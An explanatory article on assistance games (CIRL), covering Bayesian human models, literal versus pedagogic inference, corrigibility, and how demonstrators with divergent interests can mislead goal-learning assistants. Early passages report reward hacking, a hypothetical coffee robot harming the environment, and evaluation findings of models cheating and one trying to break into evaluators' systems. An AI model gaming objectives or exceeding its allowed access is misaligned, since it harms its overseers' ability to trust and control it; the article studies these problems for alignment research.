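# How assistants that learn goals from people can be deceived by the people they learn from

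## What an assistance game assumes about the person

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine, called the assistant, that work together toward a goal only the person knows. The assistant observes what the person does, infers what the person wants, and acts on that inference. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model the form that most later work uses, and the model is also called CIRL after that paper. Assistance games are part of the study of value alignment, the problem of getting machines to pursue what people want instead of a faulty substitute.

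An assistant can infer a person's goal from their actions only if it has some idea of how people with different goals act. In an assistance game, that idea is called a human model, a formula for how likely each action is under each possible goal. A person who does not act as the formula predicts can cause the assistant to infer the wrong goal, by accident or on purpose.

### Why infer a goal instead of writing it down

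A designer can give a machine a goal by writing a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and having the machine seek the highest total. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a goal to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the goal they really want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a designer rewards a robot vacuum each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the system often optimizes the objective exactly as specified, but the specification differs from what its designers intended.

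Omissions in a stated goal cause as much trouble as errors. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), describes a hypothetical coffee robot whose owner has written down a ranking of drinks. To free money for better brewing equipment, the robot buys beans from black-market growers who wreck the environment. The ranking doesn't mention the law or the environment, so this is the right decision according to the ranking.

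Current AI agents show the problem in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute gave language models hacking exercises with stated goals and limits. According to the institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked for cheating sometimes tried a shortcut that broke the rules or lay outside the task. When a configuration mistake made one exercise impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

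### From watching a person to assisting one

If people cannot write their goals down reliably, a machine might infer them from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that someone's observed behaviour maximizes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell gave early algorithms for this problem and identified its central difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits all behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

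Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two further flaws in using the method for assistance. First, a machine that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts that person's reward function will try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for the person. This is easy to fix. The second flaw is more fundamental. The method assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching, but a person teaches better by slowing down, explaining the steps and pointing out where the spare beans are.

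Their answer was to make the person and the assistant two players in one game. Its ingredients are:

- a set of world states *S*;
- two sets of actions, one for the person and one for the assistant;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function *R* that depends on the state, both actions and the true parameter θ;
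- a prior *P*₀, a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. Only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose an action, see each other's choice, and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies gives the highest expected total of discounted reward.

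*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a small kitchen as its example. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato) and cannot tell the assistant which. The person and the assistant each prepare one ingredient at a time, or none. Both score 1 if they end with the dish the person wants and 0 otherwise.

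For years researchers could solve only games of about this size. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. The paper presents assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of tuning chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. Under RLHF, an answer that fools the judge earns the same reward as a good one. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ itself, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person. The model does not similarly protect the assistant from being fooled by the person.

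### How the assistant reads an action

The assistant's belief is a list of probabilities, one for each candidate value of θ. After each human action it updates the list by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each candidate by the probability that a person with that goal would have taken the action, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

b′(θ) ∝ π(a | s; θ) × b(θ)

Here b is the old belief, b′ is the new one, and π(a | s; θ) is the human model, which gives the probability that a person whose reward parameter is θ takes action *a* in state *s*. The assistant learns about the person's goal only through π.

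π is usually the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes it as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. In this model, the probability that the person takes an action is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking that action and β is the rationality parameter. The person chooses at random when β = 0, and their choices concentrate on the best action as β grows.

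A simplified version of the kitchen shows what β does. Suppose the assistant thinks the person is equally likely to want soup or a sandwich, and the person can reach only for a tomato or for bread. The tomato is worth 1 to someone who wants soup and 0 to someone who wants a sandwich, and the bread is the reverse. If β = 1, someone who wants soup takes the tomato 73 per cent of the time and someone who wants a sandwich takes it 27 per cent of the time, so seeing the person take it raises the assistant's belief in soup from 0.50 to 0.73. The belief rises to 0.99 if β = 5 and stays at 0.50 if β = 0. A large β therefore lets a single action nearly settle what the assistant believes, whether the action is honest or misleading.

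A larger β also does not always help an honest person. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the assistant assumed its demonstrator to be, and the assistant did best at an intermediate setting. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour. When it expected near-perfect behaviour, it predicted the same path for many different goals, so the demonstrator could not show it which goal was right.

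Boltzmann models are also used outside assistance games. In RLHF, the probability that someone prefers one answer to another usually follows the same formula, with β as a fixed constant. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that this implies people's errors are uniform random noise with no systematic bias.

### Why the person teaches and the assistant learns

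The person and the assistant share the same reward, and a better-informed assistant gets more reward for both. This gives the person an incentive to teach and the assistant an incentive to learn, though the definition doesn't require the person to teach.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game about office supplies. The person moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Someone who ignores the assistant makes two of whichever item they prefer, and makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. An assistant that expects this will make 90 staples if the person makes two staples, and 50 of each item if the person makes one of each.

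If θ is 0.49, the person likes staples very slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 to them, and the assistant's 90 staples add 45.9, for a total of 46.92. One of each is worth only 1.00 but leads the assistant to make 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.02 to gain about 4. One of each is the best choice for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

A sensible person therefore departs from the behaviour that the assistant's human model predicts, in order to help the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to do this. An assistant can allow for it by treating actions as deliberate lessons, which changes what each action means and therefore what the person should do. The person gains nothing by misleading the assistant while the two share a reward, but the motive to inform it is only as strong as that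 common interest.

### Five assumptions

The game has only one human player, who both has the goal and provides the evidence about it. In the field's terms, the demonstrator, whose actions the assistant learns from, is also the principal, whose goals the assistant should serve. In real deployments, these are often different people. Hired annotators rate answers on behalf of a company and its users, and a household robot observes guests as well as owners. Hadfield-Menell's thesis mentions a self-driving car that should yield to its owner in the snow but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

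The two players also receive the same payoff. Economists have long studied employers and employees whose interests diverge, but in CIRL, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, all misalignment comes from what the assistant does not know. Cooperation is hard even when the person has no motive to mislead. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the two must learn to work together over many rounds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee them more than about 63 per cent of the reward of the best joint plan, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. If the payoffs differ, the argument that the person will teach the assistant no longer holds.

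An assistance game also assumes that the person is roughly rational. Malik and colleagues note that the original solution is optimal for the assistant only if the person always picks the best action, and they extend it to people who choose noisily, following the Boltzmann model. Real people stray further from rationality than that. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a simulated builder to maximize reward with some randomness, an approximation to the Boltzmann model. After three minutes it had finished 79 per cent of a house, while human subjects had finished 25 per cent, and it predicted their individual moves badly. Models trained on recordings of people did much better. People's errors can also be systematic, in which case collecting more answers does not average them out. Horter and colleagues cite the "Linda problem", in which most people judge that a woman is more likely to be a bank teller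 and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

A person who teaches must use the same code that the assistant uses to interpret them. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person with a red and a blue button who wants the assistant to fetch a red or a blue object. The red button can stand for either object, as long as both players use the same code. Hadfield-Menell's thesis describes a case in which the person's choices affect the world only through the assistant. One person might repeat a choice after a success and switch after a failure, while another does the opposite. Either code can work very well if the assistant interprets it correctly, but if the assistant assumes the wrong code, the pair can end up with the worst possible result even though both are trying to cooperate.

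Lastly, both players start from the same prior, and the person knows it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) observes that the person can therefore work out what the assistant believes at any moment and choose the next action accordingly. In the kitchen with β = 1, a person who thinks the assistant began at even odds will expect one tomato to bring its belief in soup to 0.73. If the assistant in fact began at 0.10, that tomato brings it only to 0.23, and the person may stop signalling too early.

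### Deceit, error and carelessness

The human model is misspecified whenever it doesn't match how a person behaves, whatever the person's motive. Deceit is the special case in which a demonstrator chooses an action because the assistant will draw a false conclusion from it. Exploitability is the most the principal can lose because a demonstrator pursues their own goals instead of acting as the human model predicts.

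Many honest people don't fit the model either. Some hurry or stop paying attention. Others do not yet know what they want, although the standard game assumes that the person knows θ from the start. Someone new to coffee tries several kinds before settling on one, and an assistant that treats every order as a settled preference will learn the wrong favourite. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested this with simulated people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward. Assistance usually helped them, but an assistant that did not account for their learning could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

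Bayes' rule has no term for motive, so a slip and a lie move the assistant's belief by the same amount. A slip does less lasting harm because the person's other actions correct it. In the kitchen example with β = 5, the model expects a wrong reach about once in 150 tries. A careless soup-lover who grabs bread one time in ten errs far more often, but each slip cancels the evidence of only one tomato, and the other tomatoes soon restore the assistant's belief in soup. A guest who wants a sandwich, in a house whose owner wants soup, reaches for bread every time, and each reach makes the assistant more certain of the wrong dish.

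## Reading the same action literally or as teaching

An assistant that expects people to teach it draws different conclusions from their actions than one that doesn't. People often interpret language with the same expectation. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a friend who mentions having eaten some of the pizza in the fridge. The sentence would still be true if the friend had eaten the whole pizza, but most listeners conclude that some is left, because a friend who wanted to inform them would have said "all" if none were left. That conclusion may be wrong if the friend wasn't choosing words carefully.

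The designer has to decide whether the assistant should interpret people's actions as teaching. If it does, its conclusions depend on people teaching as well as its model of them predicts.

### Four steps from doing to teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, build the two ways of interpreting an action from a recursion, in which each player reasons about the player before:

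- The **literal person** acts only to achieve the goal, following the Boltzmann model.
- The **literal assistant** assumes that the person is literal and applies Bayes' rule.
- The **pedagogic person** chooses actions that lead the literal assistant to the right goal.
- The **pedagogic assistant** assumes that the person is pedagogic and applies Bayes' rule.

Some papers call the pedagogic assistant "pragmatic", after the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers mean beyond the literal sense of their words. In symbols, let *d* be a demonstration (one action or a sequence of them) and let b(θ) be the assistant's belief before it sees *d*. The four players are then:

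P₀(d | θ) ∝ exp(β × reward of d under θ)

b₀(θ | d) ∝ P₀(d | θ) × b(θ)

P₁(d | θ) ∝ b₀(θ | d)^α

b₁(θ | d) ∝ P₁(d | θ) × b(θ)

The two assistants use the same rule and differ only in their model of the human. The helpfulness exponent α, taken from a model of teaching in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), sets how strongly the person favours informative demonstrations. With α = 0, the person picks a demonstration at random. With α = 1, they pick each demonstration in proportion to the probability the literal assistant would give the true goal after seeing it. With a very large α, they always pick the most informative one.

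Ho and colleagues illustrate the difference with the task of teaching the concept of even numbers by example. Three even numbers drawn at random, with repeats allowed, are as likely to be 2, 2 and 2 as 2, 18 and 202. A teacher would choose 2, 18 and 202, because a learner who sees only 2s will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2".

The recursion can continue, with a person who teaches the pedagogic assistant, an assistant that expects this, and so on. Fisac and colleagues avoid this endless sequence by solving for a pair of strategies in which the person teaches the way the assistant expects and the assistant interprets the lessons the way the person expects.

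### One walk on the pavement

In Milli and Dragan's example, an assistant knows that it may walk on the pavement and is learning whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person make one trip, for which the grass and the pavement are equally convenient. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement.

A literal person takes the pavement half the time if the grass is allowed, and always if it isn't. The literal assistant therefore multiplies its starting belief in "allowed" by 1/2, which gives 1/4, and its starting belief in "not allowed" by 1, which gives 1/2. After rescaling, its belief that the grass is allowed is 1/3.

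A pedagogic person who may walk on the grass always does so, to show the assistant that it is allowed. So if the person takes the pavement instead, the pedagogic assistant's belief in "allowed" falls to 0.

Each assistant makes a different error when it has the wrong idea of the person. If the grass is allowed and a literal person takes the pavement for no particular reason, the pedagogic assistant becomes certain that the grass is not allowed. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because the assistant now gives "allowed" a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. If the grass is not allowed and a pedagogic person takes the pavement to make that clear, the literal assistant still gives "allowed" a probability of 1/3. That is too high, but more walks on the pavement lower it to 1/5, then 1/9, and so on.

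The certainty comes from assuming a perfect teacher. If the assistant instead assumes α = 1, it expects a person who is allowed to walk on the grass to do so three times in four, and seeing one walk on the pavement lowers its probability for "allowed" to 1/5. Even a modest expectation of teaching makes the same walk stronger evidence than it is under the literal interpretation.

### Which mistake costs more

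A designer often can't know whether people will teach, so it matters which wrong assumption does more damage. Milli and Dragan proved a result that holds for every game in which the person and the assistant share one payoff. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the literal and pedagogic assistant, and U the payoff that a pair earns. Then:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

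The proof takes one step for each inequality:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is by definition the best possible assistant for a pedagogic person.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the pedagogic person departs from literal behaviour in order to do better with the literal assistant, and the proof assumes that they at least do no worse.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is by definition the best possible assistant for a literal person.

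A literal assistant with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic assistant with a literal person. The proof allows the person to teach badly or irrationally, as long as the attempt doesn't make things worse, but it assumes that the assistant responds perfectly to the kind of person it expects.

Milli and Dragan write that a pedagogic assistant with a literal person "always" does worse than a literal assistant with a pedagogic person, but the inequalities allow ties. In the grass example, the pedagogic assistant with a literal person does do worse, guessing correctly three times in four, while the literal assistant with a pedagogic person always guesses correctly. Both assistants guess "not allowed" after seeing the pavement and "allowed" after seeing the grass, so the gap comes entirely from the person's teaching.

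A designer also can't tell from the ranking alone which assistant to build. The pedagogic assistant does at least as well as the literal one with people who teach, but no better with people who don't. If a share *q* of people teach, the pedagogic assistant is better on average when *q* times its advantage with teachers is larger than (1 − *q*) times its disadvantage with everyone else. The ranking does imply that the literal assistant is more predictable, because both of its payoffs lie between the pedagogic assistant's best and worst.

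Reading a teacher's actions as teaching can help a lot. Fisac and colleagues simulated a cooking task with four possible recipes. When the person's β was 5, a pedagogic person and assistant made the right dish 97 per cent of the time, and a literal pair 46 per cent. With a much noisier person (β = 1), the figures fell to 29 and 24 per cent.

In a smaller version with two recipes, the person wants soup, but the assistant starts out believing they want salad. The person waits for one turn. The pedagogic assistant concludes that they want soup, because a pedagogic person who wanted salad would have added spinach. The literal assistant also sees the person wait, but never infers that they want soup. In all these simulations, the person behaved exactly as the assistant's model of them assumed.

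### How people teach when asked to

To test how people teach, Ho and colleagues asked 60 online workers to move a marker across a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching a yellow goal tile earned points, and white tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or take away two points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Participants played one round with each reward function and always knew which colours were safe. Half of them only had to collect points. The other half were also told that another person would watch their moves, use what they learned on a different grid, and add the resulting points to the participant's bonus. The researchers excluded two people because of missing data, which left 29 in each group.

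People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while people who were teaching walked over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth between safe tiles. The teachers revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times per round, compared with 0.10 for the other group. Both groups earned about the same reward from the grid.

A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm assumed that everyone was simply doing the task, yet it learned the true rewards better from people who were teaching. This result agrees with the middle step of Milli and Dragan's proof, in which teaching helps even an assistant that doesn't expect it.

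Milli and Dragan then gave the same demonstrations to a literal and a pedagogic assistant. Each assistant started by treating the eight reward functions as equally likely, watched a demonstration, and guessed the most probable one. The models of human behavior came from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. In the pedagogic model, the person earns points on the grid as usual, plus a bonus whenever a move raises a literal observer's belief in the true reward function.

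As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic assistant did worst with people who were only doing the task. Its accuracy with them was significantly lower than the literal assistant's accuracy with people who were teaching. The literal assistant also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were teaching, which the theorem does not predict, but this difference was not statistically significant. The safe conclusion is that the literal assistant did no worse. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic assistant did better than the literal one, so the problem was that real teachers don't behave like the model.

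### What was wrong with the model of a teacher

One possible explanation is that some people who had been asked to teach acted literally anyway. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each participant better. The literal model fitted better for 89.7 per cent of the people who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0 per cent of those asked to teach. They then simulated a population in which 70 per cent of people followed the pedagogic model and the rest followed the literal one. The pedagogic assistant's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal assistant's hardly changed.

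They also tried a model in which each person switches between the two ways of acting from one move to the next. A half-and-half mixture best described the teaching group as a whole. Even a mixture with 1 per cent of one model and 99 per cent of the other fitted far better than either model alone, probably because each model assigns almost no probability to some moves that people make. The best mixture varied a lot between individuals. When the simulated people varied in the same way, the pedagogic assistant's accuracy was again 90 per cent, compared with 97 per cent when everyone had the same half-and-half mixture.

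This explains only part of the result. A pedagogic assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time would still have outperformed the literal one, so real teachers must also differ from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify. The pedagogic assistant also did no better when it used the better-fitting mixture as its model of the human.

### Why better prediction can give worse inference

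A human model can predict people better without helping an assistant infer their goals. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a small invented data set that has two goals, A and B, and three possible actions. The table gives the number of times each action occurred and the probability that each of two human models assigns to it.

| Goal | Action | Times seen | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
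| A | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts the actions better than Model 2. It matches how often people with each goal took each action, and it assigns the nine observations four times as high a probability.

An assistant, however, has to work backwards from the action to the goal. Action 1 reveals goal A under both models, and action 3 reveals goal B, so only action 2 leaves any doubt. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds. After action 2, Model 1 leaves it at even odds, while Model 2 gives B a probability of 2/3. Action 2 occurred three times, once with goal A and twice with goal B. The probability that Model 1 assigns to the three true goals together is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. For Model 2 it is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, which is higher. (The paper's own figure for Model 2 has an extra factor of 2/3, a slip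 that would reverse the result.)

The example depends on the assistant's prior being wrong. Goal B comes up twice as often as goal A in the data, but the assistant treats them as equally likely. Model 2's mistake about action 2 happens to make up for this. If the assistant started with the right prior of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, Model 1 would also score 4/27.

That can't be what went wrong on the coloured grid, where each person demonstrated all eight reward functions and an even prior was correct. With a correct prior, no model infers goals better on average than one that describes people exactly. But the pedagogic model was inexact, and one inexact model can predict people's actions better than another yet be worse at inferring their goals. For example, a model might predict very well how often people pause, which doesn't depend on their goal, but be wrong about which way they turn. It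 could predict better overall and still mislead the assistant.

### Evidence that expecting teaching can help

People who watched the same demonstrations learned a little more when they expected to be taught. In their 2018 experiment, Ho and colleagues showed each of the 464 recorded demonstrations to new participants and asked which colours were safe. They told some observers that the demonstrator was trying to show them the answer. The odds of a correct judgement were about 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator had been teaching, and about 1.14 times as high when the observer expected teaching. The benefit of expecting teaching did not differ significantly between teaching and ordinary demonstrations, so there was no clear sign that observers were misled when they took ordinary behaviour for a lesson.

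In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues also gave the recorded demonstrations to literal and pedagogic computer models, and the results followed the same pattern as the human judgements. They scored each colour separately, whereas Milli and Dragan required the assistant to get all three right. Because the same recordings led to different results, the literal assistant's small lead with people who were teaching seems to depend on details of the model and the scoring. The theorem supports its much larger lead with people who were not teaching.

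The same paper tested an observer that estimated both the rewards and whether each demonstrator was trying to inform it, instead of assuming one interpretation in advance. The observer assigned a significantly higher probability of teaching to the people who had been asked to teach.

In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained teachers and learners to stack blocks with simulated robot arms. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a "pragmatic" learner with an ordinary teacher inferred the right goal 61 per cent of the time, and a literal learner with a pedagogic teacher 50 per cent. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the figures were 76 and 80 per cent. The result with 100 demonstrations doesn't contradict the ranking, because the paper uses "pragmatic" differently. Its pragmatic learner practises recognizing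 its own goals from its own movements and has no model of the teacher, so it isn't a pedagogic assistant in Milli and Dragan's sense and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### A ceiling on what one action can prove

In July 2026, Lazarski and Fisac replied to Milli and Dragan. They did not dispute the ranking, but argued that a pedagogic assistant responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome whether or not the assistant's model of them is accurate.

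In one example, a person and an assistant build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third block and the assistant places the last. The person wants either a squat shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Let *b* be the assistant's starting belief that the person wants the squat shape. A perfectly rational literal person who wants the squat shape always places the third block at the side. One who wants the tall shape does so half the time, because either order works. After seeing a block at the side, the literal assistant's belief in the squat shape is therefore

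b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

The calculation is the same as in the grass example, where one walk on the pavement raised the belief in "not allowed" from 1/2 to 2/3. Lazarski and Fisac call the result an inference ceiling. Assuming the person is more rational does not raise this ceiling, because placing the block at the side is already a perfect move for both shapes.

If *b* is below 1/3, the ceiling is below 1/2, and the person cannot get the squat shape. Suppose *b* is 0.2. If the person places a block at the side, the assistant's belief in the squat shape rises only to 1/3, so it completes the tall shape by putting the last block on top. If the person places a block on top, the assistant rules out the squat shape and completes the tall shape by putting the last block at the side.

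A pedagogic assistant escapes the ceiling because it expects the person to think about how a literal assistant would respond. Lazarski and Fisac suppose that this literal assistant sometimes makes mistakes, and more often when it is less sure. In their scoring, each correctly placed block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. With *b* at 0.2 and the literal assistant's own rationality parameter set to 1, their formulas give these results:

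- After a block at the side, the literal assistant puts the last block at the side 34 per cent of the time, which ruins the tall shape.
- After a block on top, it puts the last block on top only 12 per cent of the time.
- A person who wants the tall shape therefore expects 1.32 points from starting at the side and 1.76 from starting on top, so they start on top.
- A person who wants the squat shape expects 0.68 points from starting at the side and −0.24 from starting on top, so they start at the side.

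Each shape now has its own best first move. A pedagogic assistant that expects a perfectly rational teacher becomes certain of the squat shape as soon as it sees a block at the side, however unlikely it thought that shape before.

The result holds only when the person is very rational. If the assistant sets the person's β to 5 in the same example, a block at the side raises its belief in the squat shape to 0.71, which is enough to change what it builds. If it sets β to 1, its belief reaches only 0.31, and it still builds the tall shape. The general theorem also covers only games in which every goal has its own best teaching action and the person loses no reward by teaching. This excludes the office-supplies game, where the person had to give up a little reward to teach.

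### Average results and control

The block example illustrates both Milli and Dragan's ranking and Lazarski and Fisac's reply. Suppose one person in five wants the squat shape and the assistant's prior is accurate. The table gives the share of people who get the shape they want, assuming the assistants carry out their choices without mistakes and the pedagogic one expects a perfect teacher.

| | Literal assistant | Pedagogic assistant |
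|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |

The results follow the order that Milli and Dragan proved, with a tie in the middle. The pedagogic assistant does better on average if more than half of the people teach. That threshold rises as fewer people want the squat shape, and reaches 98 per cent if only one person in a hundred wants it.

The averages don't show who gets the wrong shape. The literal assistant fails everyone who wants the squat shape, whatever they do. The pedagogic assistant fails only people who want the tall shape and start at the side, and they could have avoided this by starting on top. Lazarski and Fisac give more weight to this kind of control, and call an assistant corrigible if a person can redirect it this way. People can use this control only if they know how the assistant will interpret each move.

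### Easy to correct and easy to steer

If one action can correct an assistant, one action can also mislead it. In the block example, a block at the side can at most double the literal assistant's odds on the squat shape. If its starting belief is 0.01, the block raises that belief to about 0.02. In a longer task, it would take seven such moves to bring the belief above 1/2, whereas a single move is enough for the pedagogic assistant that expects a perfect teacher.

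An owner wants the assistant to accept a correction quickly if it has misjudged them. Quick acceptance also suits a guest who wants the squat shape in a house where the owner nearly always wants the tall one. The guest places one block at the side, and the assistant interprets the move as if the owner had made it. As long as the assistant applies the same human model to both people, it can't accept the owner's correction quickly and the guest's slowly.

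A literal assistant can also be steered, and it resists only when the action would make sense under several goals. Placing one block on top rules out the squat shape for both assistants, and one step on the grass convinces both that the grass is allowed, even if the person was trespassing.

Milli and Dragan's ranking cannot show which assistant is safer with a deceiver, because it assumes that the person and the assistant share a payoff, U. The middle step of the proof relies on this assumption. If a person changes their behaviour to do better with the literal assistant, the assistant's principal also does better, because U measures both payoffs. But a deceiver changes their behaviour to raise their own payoff, which can lower the principal's.

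## When misleading the assistant pays

A person gains by deceiving an assistant only if they want something different from what the assistant is trying to achieve. In the assistance game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined, the person and the assistant have the same payoff, and a short proof shows that the person therefore gains nothing by lying to a well-designed assistant. Deception can harm the principal only if one of the game's assumptions fails.

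### Why lying gains nothing under a shared reward

Let U(H, R) be the expected total reward when the person follows strategy H and the assistant follows strategy R. Let H\* and R\* be a pair of strategies that maximizes U.

Suppose the assistant keeps to R\* while the person switches to another strategy, H′, which may include any number of lies. H′ and R\* are also a pair, so

U(H′, R\*) ≤ U(H\*, R\*)

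U is the person's own payoff, so the person has gained nothing.

This inequality averages over all the goals the person might have, but the result also holds for each goal that has some chance of occurring. If a person who wants soup could gain by lying, then lying when they want soup and following H\* otherwise would earn more on average than always following H\*. That is impossible because H\* and R\* are the best pair.

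The proof assumes that the assistant follows R\*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the best pair as what the two players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned θ, which real players may not manage. If the assistant follows another strategy, the person can gain by giving it a false belief. In the office-supplies game, someone whose θ is 0.49 makes one of each item, and the literal assistant wrongly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. The person gains from this error, and the principal gains by the same amount because they are the same person. As long as the demonstrator and the principal share a payoff, exploitability is zero however badly the assistant reasons, though the person can still mislead it by mistake.

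### Three ways interests come apart

The person an assistant learns from may not be the person it is meant to serve. For example, a guest might reach for bread in a house whose owner wants soup, or a hired annotator might prefer answers that are quick to check.

The assistant may also have duties to other people, or limits that the principal dislikes. If a household assistant will order wine only for adults, a sixteen-year-old has a motive to shop like an adult. Flatmates who share an assistant have a similar motive to exaggerate what they need. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing objectives as a possible extension of their model.

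What a person wants during the interaction may differ from the goal the assistant is meant to learn. Someone who has asked an assistant to help them eat less sugar may later want biscuits and falsely tell it they are for a guest. Payment can create a similar conflict. If an employer pays a clerk for each demonstration of how to file a document, the clerk gains by producing many hasty ones, even if the clerk will later rely on the assistant that learns from them. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with coloured tiles by adding the observer's points to the teacher's bonus.

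### A neighbour who wants the grass left alone

The grass example from Milli and Dragan shows how much a principal can lose. Suppose the owner of the assistant gains 3 each time it crosses the grass if the grass is allowed, and loses 1 each time if it isn't. Keeping to the pavement is worth 0. If the assistant's belief that the grass is allowed is *b*, it expects crossing to be worth

3b − (1 − b) = 4b − 1

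so it crosses whenever *b* is above 1/4. It starts at 1/2, and would therefore cross if it learned nothing more.

Walking on the grass is allowed, but a neighbour would like it left alone. The assistant watches the neighbour and applies its usual model of humans. The neighbour finds both routes equally convenient, so they walk on the pavement every time.

The pedagogic assistant that expects a perfect teacher stops crossing after one walk, because its belief falls to 0. Expecting a less perfect teacher (α = 1) doesn't help, because one walk then lowers its belief to 1/5, and it also stops crossing. The literal assistant's belief falls to 1/3 after one walk. Crossing is then still worth 1/3 of a point, so it continues to cross. After a second walk its belief is 1/5, crossing is worth −1/5, and it stays on the pavement. Once either assistant stops crossing, the owner loses 3 points on every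 trip.

Some of this loss would occur without deceit. An honest literal neighbour who may use the grass would also take the pavement twice in a row one time in four, by chance. If the literal assistant watches two walks, the owner loses 0.75 per trip on average with an honest neighbour and 3 with a deceitful one, so deceit accounts for 2.25. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of walks.

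| Walks watched | Literal assistant's belief after only pavement | Owner's loss per trip, deceitful neighbour | Average loss, honest literal neighbour | Loss due to deceit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 3 | 0.38 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1/17 | 3 | 0.19 | 2.81 |

The more the literal assistant observes, the safer it is with honest people and the more easily this neighbour can exploit it. An honest person who is free to use the grass will eventually step on it and so reveal this, but the neighbour never steps on it.

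A literal reading therefore delays the manipulation without preventing it. Greater initial confidence lengthens the delay only a little, because each walk halves the assistant's odds that the grass is allowed. The neighbour needs five walks if the literal assistant starts with a belief of 0.9 that the grass is allowed, and nine if it starts at 0.99.

The owner can undo the damage more easily with the literal assistant. If it sees the owner walk across the grass, its belief that the grass is allowed jumps to 1, because nobody in its model walks on forbidden grass. The pedagogic assistant's model also rules out walking on forbidden grass, but by then the assistant has given "allowed" a probability of zero. Bayes' rule gives no answer when every explanation has been ruled out, so a designer would have to add another rule for starting again.

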